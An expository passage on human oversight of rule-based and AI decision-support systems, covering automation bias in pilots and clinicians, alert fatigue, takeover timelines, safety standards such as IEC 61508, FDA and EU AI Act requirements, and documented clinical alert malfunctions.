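Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, tested what experienced people do with a bad recommendation. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to change a flight's route because of storms. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version:

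- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes and the computer worked out details such as fuel use.
- In the constraints version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case began.

All the pilots trained on their version and then worked through the same four cases. The hard one was the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. By default, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could merge, although a western route was safer. The program searched for routes and did not use elicited rules to judge the weather, but it was brittle in a familiar way because it treated the forecast as certain.

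One of the ten pilots using the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three using the constraints version and four using the automatic version. These groups are small, and if the version made no difference, a gap of at least four to one in that direction would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The first case gives stronger evidence that the suggestions changed pilots' thinking, because pilots who had to draw their own routes compared more alternatives and more often left a wider margin around the storm.

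In the San Antonio case, pilots with the automatic version were more likely than the others to explore different directions in detail, so simple laziness does not explain the bad choices. Several worked out a western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterward that he would prefer the western route. Smith and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. A supervisor who told these pilots to check the computer's work would have been asking for something they were already doing.

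Leaving the work to people also had drawbacks. The one pilot who chose the eastern route with the sketching version reached it through a series of local decisions, without comparing it with a western one. Another pilot used 24% more fuel than the sensible route needed. In the second case, four of the ten pilots with the sketching version took a slower southern route, and three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. The computer's suggestions helped in this more ordinary case, which would have given pilots good reason to trust the computer in the next one.

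In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) reported on the pilots together with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith and colleagues concluded that a recommendation early in a person's own work can change how the person sees the situation and compares the alternatives. Someone who sees the computer's answer first is therefore more likely to make the same mistake, which makes them less useful as an independent check.

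### A blood bank system that criticized

The computer can also comment on a person's work after they have done it. Researchers at Ohio State University built the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) to do this in hospital blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist tests the patient's blood for antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. Missing one can cause a dangerous reaction.

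Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich (2020) compared two roles for the computer in a pilot study of 32 certified technologists, run in the 1990s and later put online by a journal. One design completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The other monitored the technologist's own analysis and pointed out mistakes. Technologists made 29% more errors with the first design than with the second.

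*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) then compared the critic with no computer support. Across four cases, the group with the critic made significantly fewer wrong diagnoses. The probability of a difference that large by chance was below 0.000005, which makes luck an implausible explanation but does not measure how many errors the critic prevented. Unlike the pilot study, this comparison did not include a system that proposed answers, which might also have done better than no support.

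An expert system that critiques doctors' plans misses whatever its rules leave out. If MYCIN had critiqued plans instead of proposing its own, it would not have flagged a plan to treat a cholera patient with tetracycline alone, and a careless doctor could have taken the lack of comment as approval. But having the doctor write a plan first protects against some omissions that the rules cannot detect. She would probably have thought of fluids before seeing the program's comments, and the program would have had no rule advising against them.

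An expert system can critique a person's decision only if the person decides first. In closed-loop ventilator weaning, the system acts first and the clinician has to check its actions, usually while watching many other patients.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

Recent medical experiments mostly use learned models rather than rule-based systems, but the clinician's task of judging a recommendation is similar. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also displayed an explanation, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

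Experienced clinicians are better at catching a system's errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong.

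Training in the use of AI does not remove the effect either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all had such training. Physicians who could see error-free advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases.

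All three experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate, and none put a real patient at risk. Clinicians might be more careful on a ward. They might also be less careful, because a system that has been right 500 times in a row gives them little reason to look closely at the next recommendation. It is hard to tell from records how carefully staff check advice. Staff applied most of the advisory weaning system's advice, but a high acceptance rate could mean either that the advice was good or that nobody was checking it.

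### Alert fatigue

Builders often add alarms so that people do not have to watch the system constantly. Staff who receive many alarms that need no action start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the doctor knew about the interaction and had planned for it. Even with the near hard stop in the warfarin trial, clinicians reordered the drug within 10 minutes in about 43% of cases.

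Some alarm fatigue is almost unavoidable when dangers are rare, because false alarms usually outnumber real ones. Suppose a ventilator patient is in danger during 1 of every 1,000 hours, and an alarm detects 90% of the dangerous hours but also sounds in 2% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 hours, staff can expect 0.9 real alarms and 20 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 23 is real. If the builder makes the alarm more sensitive, so that it detects 99% of the dangerous hours but sounds in 10% of the safe ones, only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, and a nurse who hears it has less reason to hurry.

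Woods reports the same effect from mathematical studies of a machine monitor that passes its output to a human. The output quickly loses value as evidence if the monitor is biased toward one answer, even when it is sensitive. The human and machine together can perform worse than the machine alone. A team that tunes an alarm should therefore measure how often staff respond correctly, because that rate can fall while the alarm's detection rate rises.

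### How long a person has to take over

The time available to intervene starts when someone could first notice the problem, which may be well after the wrong action, and it can end well before the injury. Two invented timelines illustrate this, though real cases can be faster or slower.

In the first, a closed-loop ventilator has the rule "IF blood oxygen is low, THEN raise the pressure". The patient's oxygen is low because air is leaking from a lung into the chest, and raising the pressure forces more air through the leak.

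| Minute | Patient and system | What staff could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Air begins to leak from the lung | Nothing on the monitor |
| 2 | Oxygen falls below 90%, and the system raises the pressure: the wrong action | An oxygen alarm, and one side of the chest moving less: the first chance to notice |
| 7 | Oxygen is still low, and the system raises the pressure again | Falling blood pressure |
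| 12 | The heart stops | Several alarms at once |
| 16 | Without resuscitation, brain damage becomes irreversible | |

Suppose a nurse reaches the bed one minute after the alarm and spends three minutes checking the breathing tube, the lungs and the equipment. A doctor takes four minutes to arrive and one minute to release the trapped air. The patient is treated at minute 11, one minute before the heart would have stopped. If the nurse first waits two minutes to see whether the alarm stops by itself, treatment comes at minute 13, after the heart has stopped. Waiting would be an understandable habit on a ward like the one in Leeds, where most alarms stopped by themselves.

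Switching off the system at minute 3 would prevent the second increase in pressure but would not remove the air. To take over, the nurse would have to perform a procedure for which they may have no authority or training.

The second timeline covers the reactor whose computer froze the cooling valve after a false low-oil signal. It uses the earlier assumption that the reaction rate doubles with every 10°C rise, and a new one that the condenser can remove at most 400 kW with the valve fully open.

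| Minute | Temperature | Reactor | What operators could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60°C | The computer freezes the cooling valve: the wrong action | An alarm about gearbox oil |
| 4 | 65°C | The reaction speeds up | A rising temperature, if someone looks: the first realistic chance to notice |
| 6 | 70°C | The reaction releases 400 kW | Nothing new, but opening the valve will soon no longer be enough |
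| 9 | 80°C | The temperature rises by over 5°C per minute | A high-temperature alarm, if engineers set it at 80°C |
| 11 | 100°C | The batch reaches the dangerous temperature | |

Opening the valve works only for about the first six minutes. After that, the reaction produces heat faster than the condenser can remove it, and the operator would need a more drastic measure, such as adding a chemical that stops the reaction. An operator who looked only at the final temperature would think there were 11 minutes to act. An alarm at 80°C comes about three minutes too late for the valve. One at 65°C leaves about two minutes to open it, but might also sound during many normal batches.

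In the ventilator case, staff get an early alarm about the right patient but can easily misread its cause. In the reactor, the alarm sends operators to the wrong machine. Both timelines assume that someone is nearby and free to respond. Krebsbach and Musliner's *Plant + Control System + Human* (2003) argues from anecdotes about industrial plants that human weaknesses and brittle automation make a bad combination, but anecdotes cannot show how often this causes harm. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Russell and colleagues, describes how this happens in aviation, where the automation helps while all goes well, then fails abruptly and leaves the problem to someone who has not been following it.

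Woods gives the example of a computer chip design program that lays out nearly all of the wiring, then leaves the last five wires for the engineer. Because the engineer does not know why the program placed anything where it did, he has to rethink the whole layout. He can take an afternoon to do this, but a nurse who takes over a ventilator at 3:00 a.m. may have to reconstruct six hours of automatic changes while the patient gets worse.

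### Designs that make errors easier to catch

The evidence favors some ways of involving people over others:

| Design choice | What it helps a person do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criticize the person's plan instead of proposing one | Think of a better action | Impossible when the system acts first |
| Offer several alternatives | Compare actions | People may not look beyond the list |
| Display the limits of the system's scope | Notice an unsuitable case | Covers only limits that the builders know |
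| Show reasons with the advice | Notice a wrong fact or rule | Leaves out facts that no rule considers |
| State in each alarm what the system cannot judge | Look in the right place | Adds text that staff may stop reading |
| Practice manual control | Take over | Takes staff time, and rare emergencies need a simulator |

Criticism has the best direct support here, from the blood bank studies. Where the computer must make suggestions, Smith and colleagues propose that it show the best route in each direction, such as one north of a storm and one south of it, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that pilots may then fixate on the listed routes and miss a better one. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a system that instead helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight and makes no recommendations, to avoid biasing them. A pilot who used such a system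 every day would already know the situation when an emergency began. A ventilator could similarly show the trend in a patient's effort and oxygen all night, next to each change it made.

A system's explanations are less useful for catching errors than builders once hoped. A displayed rule can help a doctor who knows that one of its conditions is false, but explanations did not reliably protect the clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment from the system's errors. Woods met commercial developers who were reluctant to show the rules behind an answer because competitors could learn from them. A buyer who wants readable explanations may have to ask for them in the contract.

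Scope limits and alarm messages have less experimental support, but they directly address the failures in the two timelines. A ventilator could display "Does not detect air leaks or heart failure" beside each increase in pressure. The reactor's alarm could have read "Gearbox oil low. Cooling valve frozen. Check reactor temperature." The builders knew that the computer would freeze the valve, so they could have written this message without foreseeing the accident. The operators would then have learned at minute 0 that the valve was frozen, with six minutes left to open it.

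People can lose a skill when a machine does the task for them and they get less practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find polyps. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterward. The study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

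How people practice also affects what they learn. Obradovich, Smith and colleagues (2020) compared two groups of 15 students learning to identify antibodies. None of the students whose instructor used a tutoring program solved the first test case, but 87% solved the later ones. The other group used the program with its tutoring functions turned off and improved by only 20%. So if a hospital occasionally switches off its weaning system to let staff adjust the support themselves, someone should review their decisions with them. The hospital will still need a simulator for the air leak, because a nurse may work for years without seeing one.

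## What standards and regulators require before use

Before a closed-loop system goes into service, an assessor independent of the builder, such as a regulator or a certification company, usually has to decide whether the proofs, tests and trials justify using it.

### The safety case

Assessors often decide whether to approve a system for use based on its safety case. Gurr (1997), in *Knowledge engineering in the communication of information for safety critical systems*, describes a safety case as a collection of documents and data that together argue that a design is acceptably safe. Each part makes a claim, gives evidence for it, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The explanation matters because a team can attach strong evidence to the wrong claim. For example, a team might cite a proof that the system stays within a pressure limit as evidence that each setting suits the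 patient, which the proof does not show.

Gurr takes three kinds of safety argument from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. The argument from construction is that a system is safe because a sound process produced it. The argument from induction relies on tests, and the argument from deduction on a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification. All three eventually appeal to an authority, because the reader has to accept that the process, the tests or the mathematical model is adequate. Published standards are among the most powerful authorities a builder can cite.

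A safety case for a weaning system like NéoGanesh might start with the claim that it is acceptably safe for adults in one intensive care unit, with a nurse nearby and a separate oxygen alarm. The team would then divide this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules reflect good practice | Construction | Interview records and review by outside specialists | Experts leave things out |
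| The support stays between 8 and 20 cm H2O | Deduction | A proof, and tests of a separate limiter | A setting inside the limits can still be wrong |
| Patients do at least as well as with usual care | Induction | A trial of 1,000 patients | Even with no harm, it excludes only risks above about 0.3% |
| Staff can take over in time | Induction | Simulated emergencies with the unit's nurses | Nurses may respond more slowly on a busy night |
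| Patients whom the rule authors did not foresee will not come to serious harm | All three | Scope checks, limits, alarms and a fallback | Nobody knows how many such patients there are |

The last claim is the weakest. Suppose 1 patient in 500 is outside what the authors foresaw, scope checks exclude 60% of them, and the other protections prevent harm in 80% of the rest. The risk of harm is then 1/500 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 1 in 6,250 patients. The team can roughly estimate the two percentages by running invented unusual patients through a simulator, but it has no evidence for the 1 in 500 figure. If the true figure is 1 in 50, the risk is 1 in 625.

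Assumptions that nobody wrote down can also undermine a safety case. Gurr describes a safety-critical system in which one component read data from two buffers, or temporary stores, and combined them. Its designers built a formal model of the system and explored it with a verification tool. They found that a sequence of actions they expected to trigger a shutdown could finish without a shutdown or an error message. They had assumed that certain linked actions would happen too quickly for anything to come between them. Nobody had recorded this assumption, and peer review had missed it. A ventilator team could assume that the respiratory rate and the carbon dioxide value always come from the same minute. Writing that down would let an assessor ask what happens when one sensor is slow.

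### Safety integrity levels in plant control

For industrial plants, the general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to each safety function separately, such as "keep the catalyst valve shut if the cooling flow is too low". The team gives each function a safety integrity level (SIL) according to how much it has to reduce the risk:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously | Who assesses it |
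|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | An independent department or organization |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | An independent organization |

If a rule base gives a reactor a dangerous cooling command once in 5 years, and the company will accept an overheated reactor once in 10,000 years, a separate interlock may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 of those commands. That limit puts the interlock in safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The rule base needs no SIL, because the interlock provides the protection.

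In this arrangement, the standard does not let the team claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for the rule base, or about one failure in 11 years. This limit helps with unforeseen cases, because a team that believed its rules went wrong only once in 1,000 years could otherwise justify a much weaker interlock.

Failure-rate figures are less useful when the rules themselves perform the safety function. They suit equipment that wears out or breaks at random, whereas a rule with a missing exception gives the wrong action every time the case arises. To address such design mistakes, IEC 61508 recommends development techniques more or less strongly depending on the safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 second edition recommends formal methods, such as proof, at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4. An assessor can check that a team used the right techniques, but this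 check doesn't show how many exceptions the team missed.

The standard has long discouraged the use of AI. Gurr reported that a 1995 draft, then called IEC 1508, strongly recommended against AI techniques in all but the least demanding safety uses. He thought this made knowledge-based systems very unlikely to be acceptable in critical roles, and suggested using them to organize and present safety cases instead.

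The second edition's entry is narrower, covering AI used to correct faults. It makes no recommendation on this use at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A team can still use a technique the standard advises against if it justifies the choice to the assessor. NASA's thruster program would fit this entry well because it diagnosed a fault and chose a response, but it is less clear that a rule base for ordinary control would. IEC committees have been preparing a third edition, so builders may need to check which edition applies to them.

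Newer work is less restrictive. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. A fixed rule base arguably belongs in the first class because engineers can analyze it like other software. But those standards give no way to establish that the experts mentioned every exception. The report also contains no binding requirements. The ISO and IEC have been developing a specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

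The most detailed guidance written for expert systems comes from the nuclear industry. In 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG/CR-6316, a set of guidelines prepared jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute. NUREG/CR-6316 identifies 153 methods for checking conventional software and considers which ones also work for the parts of an expert system. To help teams choose their checks, it ranks the methods for three classes of system, based on the system's complexity and how much depends on it.

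### Closed-loop medical devices

IEC 60601-1-10 is a standard for closed-loop medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers seeking approval for such devices use it or an equivalent method. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers infusion systems, automated anesthesia, and ventilators that respond to blood oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide. Manufacturers do not have to follow the guidance, but they must still meet the underlying law.

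It advises manufacturers of rule-based controllers to examine the clinical evidence for the rules and identify any difference between how a study applied them and how the device will. Suppose doctors in a study lowered pressure support by 2 cm H2O at most once an hour. Going from 14 to 8 cm H2O would have taken them at least two hours, counting from the first reduction to the third. A device that applies the same rule every 5 minutes could do it in 10 minutes. The study would be weak evidence for the device, even though the rule is worded the same.

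Other recommendations could expose some of the failures that rule bases are prone to:

| What the FDA recommends | Problem it could expose |
|---|---|
| Compare the information that clinicians use with what the device measures | A deciding fact with no variable |
| Study how control loops on the same patient affect each other | Two sound rules that combine badly |
| Decide how the controller responds to poor or missing signals | A faulty reading, or no rule firing |
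| Define the conditions for starting automatic control | A patient outside the intended scope |
| Test whether users can take over in fallback mode | A handover that takes too long |

The first comparison is especially useful because it would show an assessor which information the rules do not use. A doctor weaning a patient considers the heart, alertness and blood oxygen, none of which were among NéoGanesh's three inputs.

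The guidance also describes how a device that keeps a measurement steady can hide a patient's decline, because the alarm for that measurement never sounds. For example, a ventilator might hold a patient's respiratory rate at 24 breaths per minute by raising pressure support from 10 to 18 cm H2O overnight. Without automation, the rate would have risen and the alarm would have brought a nurse. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show current and past treatment and alert users when it approaches its limits. It also recommends logging settings, mode changes and staff interventions to help investigate failures.

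### When the FDA regulates advice

Some advisory software escapes this kind of review. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous sensor readings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
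3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version on January 29 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the first revision, found useful clarifications but no fundamental move toward deregulation. Under the current version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

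The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions, but under a different criterion. An earlier version of its guidance relied on the third criterion, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The FDA now applies the fourth, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation.

The FDA has not ruled on the older systems in this table, but its criteria suggest these answers:

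| System | Regulated as a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NéoGanesh | Yes | It analyzes sensor readings and changes the treatment |
| VM | Probably | It only gives advice, but it analyzes repeated sensor readings |
| MYCIN, for meningitis | Probably | The decision is urgent |
| An antibiotic adviser for a mild infection | Probably not | It can meet all four criteria |
| A warning about warfarin and an antibiotic | Probably not | The FDA lists drug interaction warnings as acceptable support |
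| A near hard stop for the same two drugs | Unclear | It may direct the clinician's judgment |

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the patients in their data and any groups for whom performance is untested. The output should also identify missing or unexpected inputs. This information would help a clinician notice that a patient differs from those in the validation study. But if the software is not a device, no FDA reviewer checks these descriptions before use, so protection depends largely on the clinician.

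### When a rule base counts as AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, and rule-based systems are borderline cases. The main test is whether a system infers how to produce its outputs. A system does not have to learn to qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include expert systems that reason from encoded human knowledge, such as early systems for medical diagnosis.

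But the guidelines also exclude software that automatically follows fixed, human-written rules, and some programs based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions with predefined rules. One passage mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems that count as AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds the treatment of knowledge-based methods unclear.

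MYCIN would probably count as AI under the EU AI Act because it chained rules to reach a diagnosis. NéoGanesh probably would too, but a pump that only compares a dose with a limit would not. A decision table with 21 rows is harder to classify. A system might even fall outside the definition if its developer rewrote the rules as ordinary code, as Rushby and Crow did with NASA's thruster program, though it would be just as dangerous. The Commission's guidelines warn against applying the definition mechanically, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

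Counting as AI brings few duties unless the system is also high-risk. There are two main routes for the systems discussed here:

- A medical device is high-risk if it is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. That law puts closed-loop devices that treat patients according to their own diagnosis in its highest risk class, so a weaning system that counts as AI would qualify. Most software that advises on diagnosis or treatment also needs outside assessment.
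- An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A rule base that protects a city's water pressure could qualify. A private chemical reactor is not on this list, although machinery law may apply to it.

A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives builders more time by setting fixed, later dates for the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties begin on December 2, 2027, for the infrastructure route and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the original general date as August 2, 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*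 (2026) explains that the delay should allow the necessary standards and support to be ready first.

Medical device law applies in the meantime, so a ventilator still needs approval. The delay affects the AI Act's additional duties, such as designing for human oversight, keeping logs and managing risks throughout the system's life.

### Evidence about unforeseen cases

Much of what these rules require is limited to what teams can reasonably foresee. IEC 61508 requires teams to identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances. The FDA recommends testing closed-loop devices in normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. These requirements can lead teams to anticipate more risks, but they do not measure which risks the teams have missed.

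| Rules | Evidence required or recommended | What depends on the team's process |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Failure figures for the safety function's equipment | Finding mistakes in the rules |
| FDA, closed-loop devices | Clinical support for the rules, and results from worst-case tests | Choosing the worst cases |
| FDA, advice that is not a device | No submission before use | Describing the limits honestly |
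| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test results against measures and thresholds set in advance | Identifying the risks to test |

Even fallback modes can depend on the manufacturer's foresight. Under the FDA's definition, a device enters fallback after it detects a fault, but a patient with an unforeseen illness can be in danger while every part of the device works. The FDA's guidance also recommends detecting unsafe conditions more generally, which is better, but the manufacturer still has to decide which conditions to look for. The guidance gives no specific recommendations for clinical studies, so the number of patients studied depends on the device and on discussions with the FDA.

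The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence about unforeseen problems when it discusses users. It acknowledges that some errors people make with automation cannot be predicted until they use a device in realistic conditions, and it recommends collecting data in clinical studies on how users respond, including when faults occur.

An assessor could ask for something similar about patients. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate what share of a population belongs to types missing from a sample, by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once by the sample size. Suppose reviewers watch a weaning system in shadow mode with 1,000 patients and sort them into types that need different treatment. If 12 types appear only once, there is about a 1.2% chance that the next patient belongs to a type the reviewers have not seen.

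That is six times the 1 in 500 that the safety case assumed. If the rules mishandled every new type and the other protections worked as before, the risk of harm would be about 1 in 1,040 patients instead of 1 in 6,250. The rules may handle some new types well, so the true risk could be lower. But the estimate depends on reviewers recognizing new types of patient. If they see only the system's inputs, they may group a patient with a failing heart with everyone else.

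## Monitoring and changing the rules in service

Approval covers one version of the rules under the conditions the team tested. Hospitals later buy new drugs and sensors, and plants change their equipment, so a rule can give the wrong result even though nobody has edited it.

### How a sound rule becomes unsafe

A change of units is the simplest example. The weaning rules described earlier lower the pressure support only if exhaled carbon dioxide is below 55 mmHg. If the hospital replaces its sensors with models that report in kilopascals, a patient with a high value of 60 mmHg will have a reading of 8. That reading meets the rule's condition, as will every other patient's, so the limit no longer protects anyone. An alarm for several patients with readings below 10 at the same time would reveal the mistake within minutes.

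Plant modifications can make a limit out of date in the same way. The reactor interlock in an earlier example kept the catalyst valve shut until 4.8 kg of cooling water per second was flowing, enough to remove 200 kW. If engineers switch to a more active catalyst that releases 300 kW, the jacket needs about 7.1 kg per second, but the interlock still opens the valve at 4.8 kg per second.

Whether a rule covers a new drug depends on how the rule identifies drugs. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that reminded doctors to check blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, once a year. When Equetro, a new brand of the drug, came out, the medical center added it to the ordering system but not to the rule, so doctors received no reminders for patients who took it.

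In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) report the opposite problem. An alert was supposed to fire for smokers who were not taking a drug to help them quit. It identified those drugs by ingredient, including varenicline. In 2021, the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, which automatically joined the alert's list of quitting drugs when it entered the hospital's drug database. The alert then did not fire for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

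A rule that lists individual drug products misses new ones, while a rule that lists ingredients picks up new products it should not cover. Wright and colleagues suggest limiting ingredient lists by the way patients take the drug, even if only one way exists today. They also want software to flag each new form of an existing drug, but someone still has to judge how it affects each rule.

A policy change can also affect a rule. At the Mayo Clinic, an alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues found that overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025). Technical reviewers found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change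 to it.

### Four malfunctions at a Boston hospital

The best-documented failures of rules in service involve clinical reminders, which are only advisory. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital. They compared how often each alert fired with how often they estimated it should have, allowing for weekends and gradual growth.

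| Reminder | What went wrong | Effect | Duration | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule did not | About 9,800 missing alerts | Over 3 years | The alert failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | About 177,000 missing alerts | 850 days | Researchers reviewed graphs of past alerts |
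| All reminders | A software upgrade had an unintended effect | About 859,000 extra alerts | A few days | Users complained immediately |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | An outside drug classification service failed after a restart | About 70,000 extra alerts | 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

Extra alerts are easy to notice. During the upgrade fault, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed a reminder for a mammogram. The problem of missing alerts lasted for years because doctors who received no reminder had nothing to report.

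The lead-test rule was also hard to investigate. The added conditions concerned the child's sex and smoking status, but whoever added them left the values blank, so both conditions were always false and the rule could not fire. The hospital's change log listed no edits to the rule since 2006, and a software fault made the automatic log unreliable, so the researchers had to restore backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like. By then the rule was working again, because someone had removed the conditions in 2011, also without recording the change.

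These counts overstate the number of patients affected, because an alert can fire several times for the same patient. Wright and colleagues did not measure how many patients were harmed. *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?*, a legal analysis, notes that some of the serious clinical lapses attributed to decision support systems have harmed patients.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction at their organization, and 19 said malfunctions occurred at least once a year. Eighteen named software upgrades as a cause, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and nine had found them through ongoing testing. The survey cannot give a national rate because it omits malfunctions that nobody had noticed, and because the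 respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, where those with problems may have been more likely to answer.

Later studies found similar faults elsewhere. Wright, Ai and colleagues collected 68 malfunctions from 14 sites in the United States. The most common causes were mistakes in designing or building the rule, followed by new codes and drugs that the rule did not include. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues examined 226 alert rules over five years and found 21 suspicious changes in 8,300 alert-months (one alert running for one month). If all 21 were malfunctions, a hospital with 200 such rules could expect a new malfunction about every two months.

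### Tracing a fall in one rule's firing rate

The amiodarone reminder shows how slowly a rule can fail. Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats and often affects the thyroid gland. The rule suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a test in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients, who received the new one, would not have qualified for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore stayed normal for a year, then declined gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

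A hypothetical example shows why this is easy to overlook. Suppose the alert normally fires 900 times a month, and a fifth of the long-term patients stop taking the drug each year. From the second year on, the count falls by just under 2% a month, or about 17 alerts at first. If the firings were independent, the monthly count would typically vary by about 30 (the square root of 900) by chance, so comparing each month with the previous one would show nothing unusual.

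Comparing each month with the original level works better. A warning line at 810, which is below the normal count by three times its typical variation, would rarely produce a false alarm. The count would cross this line about 18 months after the code changed. Real counts vary more than this assumes because one patient can trigger several alerts, so a practical warning line would have to be lower, and the warning would come later.

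An engineer who receives the warning could trace the cause like this:

1. Check the other rules. If they fire at their usual rates, the inference engine is probably working.
2. Count the patients who meet each condition. Suppose the pharmacy lists 1,000 patients who have taken amiodarone for over a year, but the rule's drug condition matches only 895 of them.
3. Look for what the other 105 have in common. All of them started the drug after November 2009.
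4. Compare one of their records with an older patient's. The drug's code is 7099 instead of 40.
5. Make the rule accept both codes, and check that the firing rate recovers.

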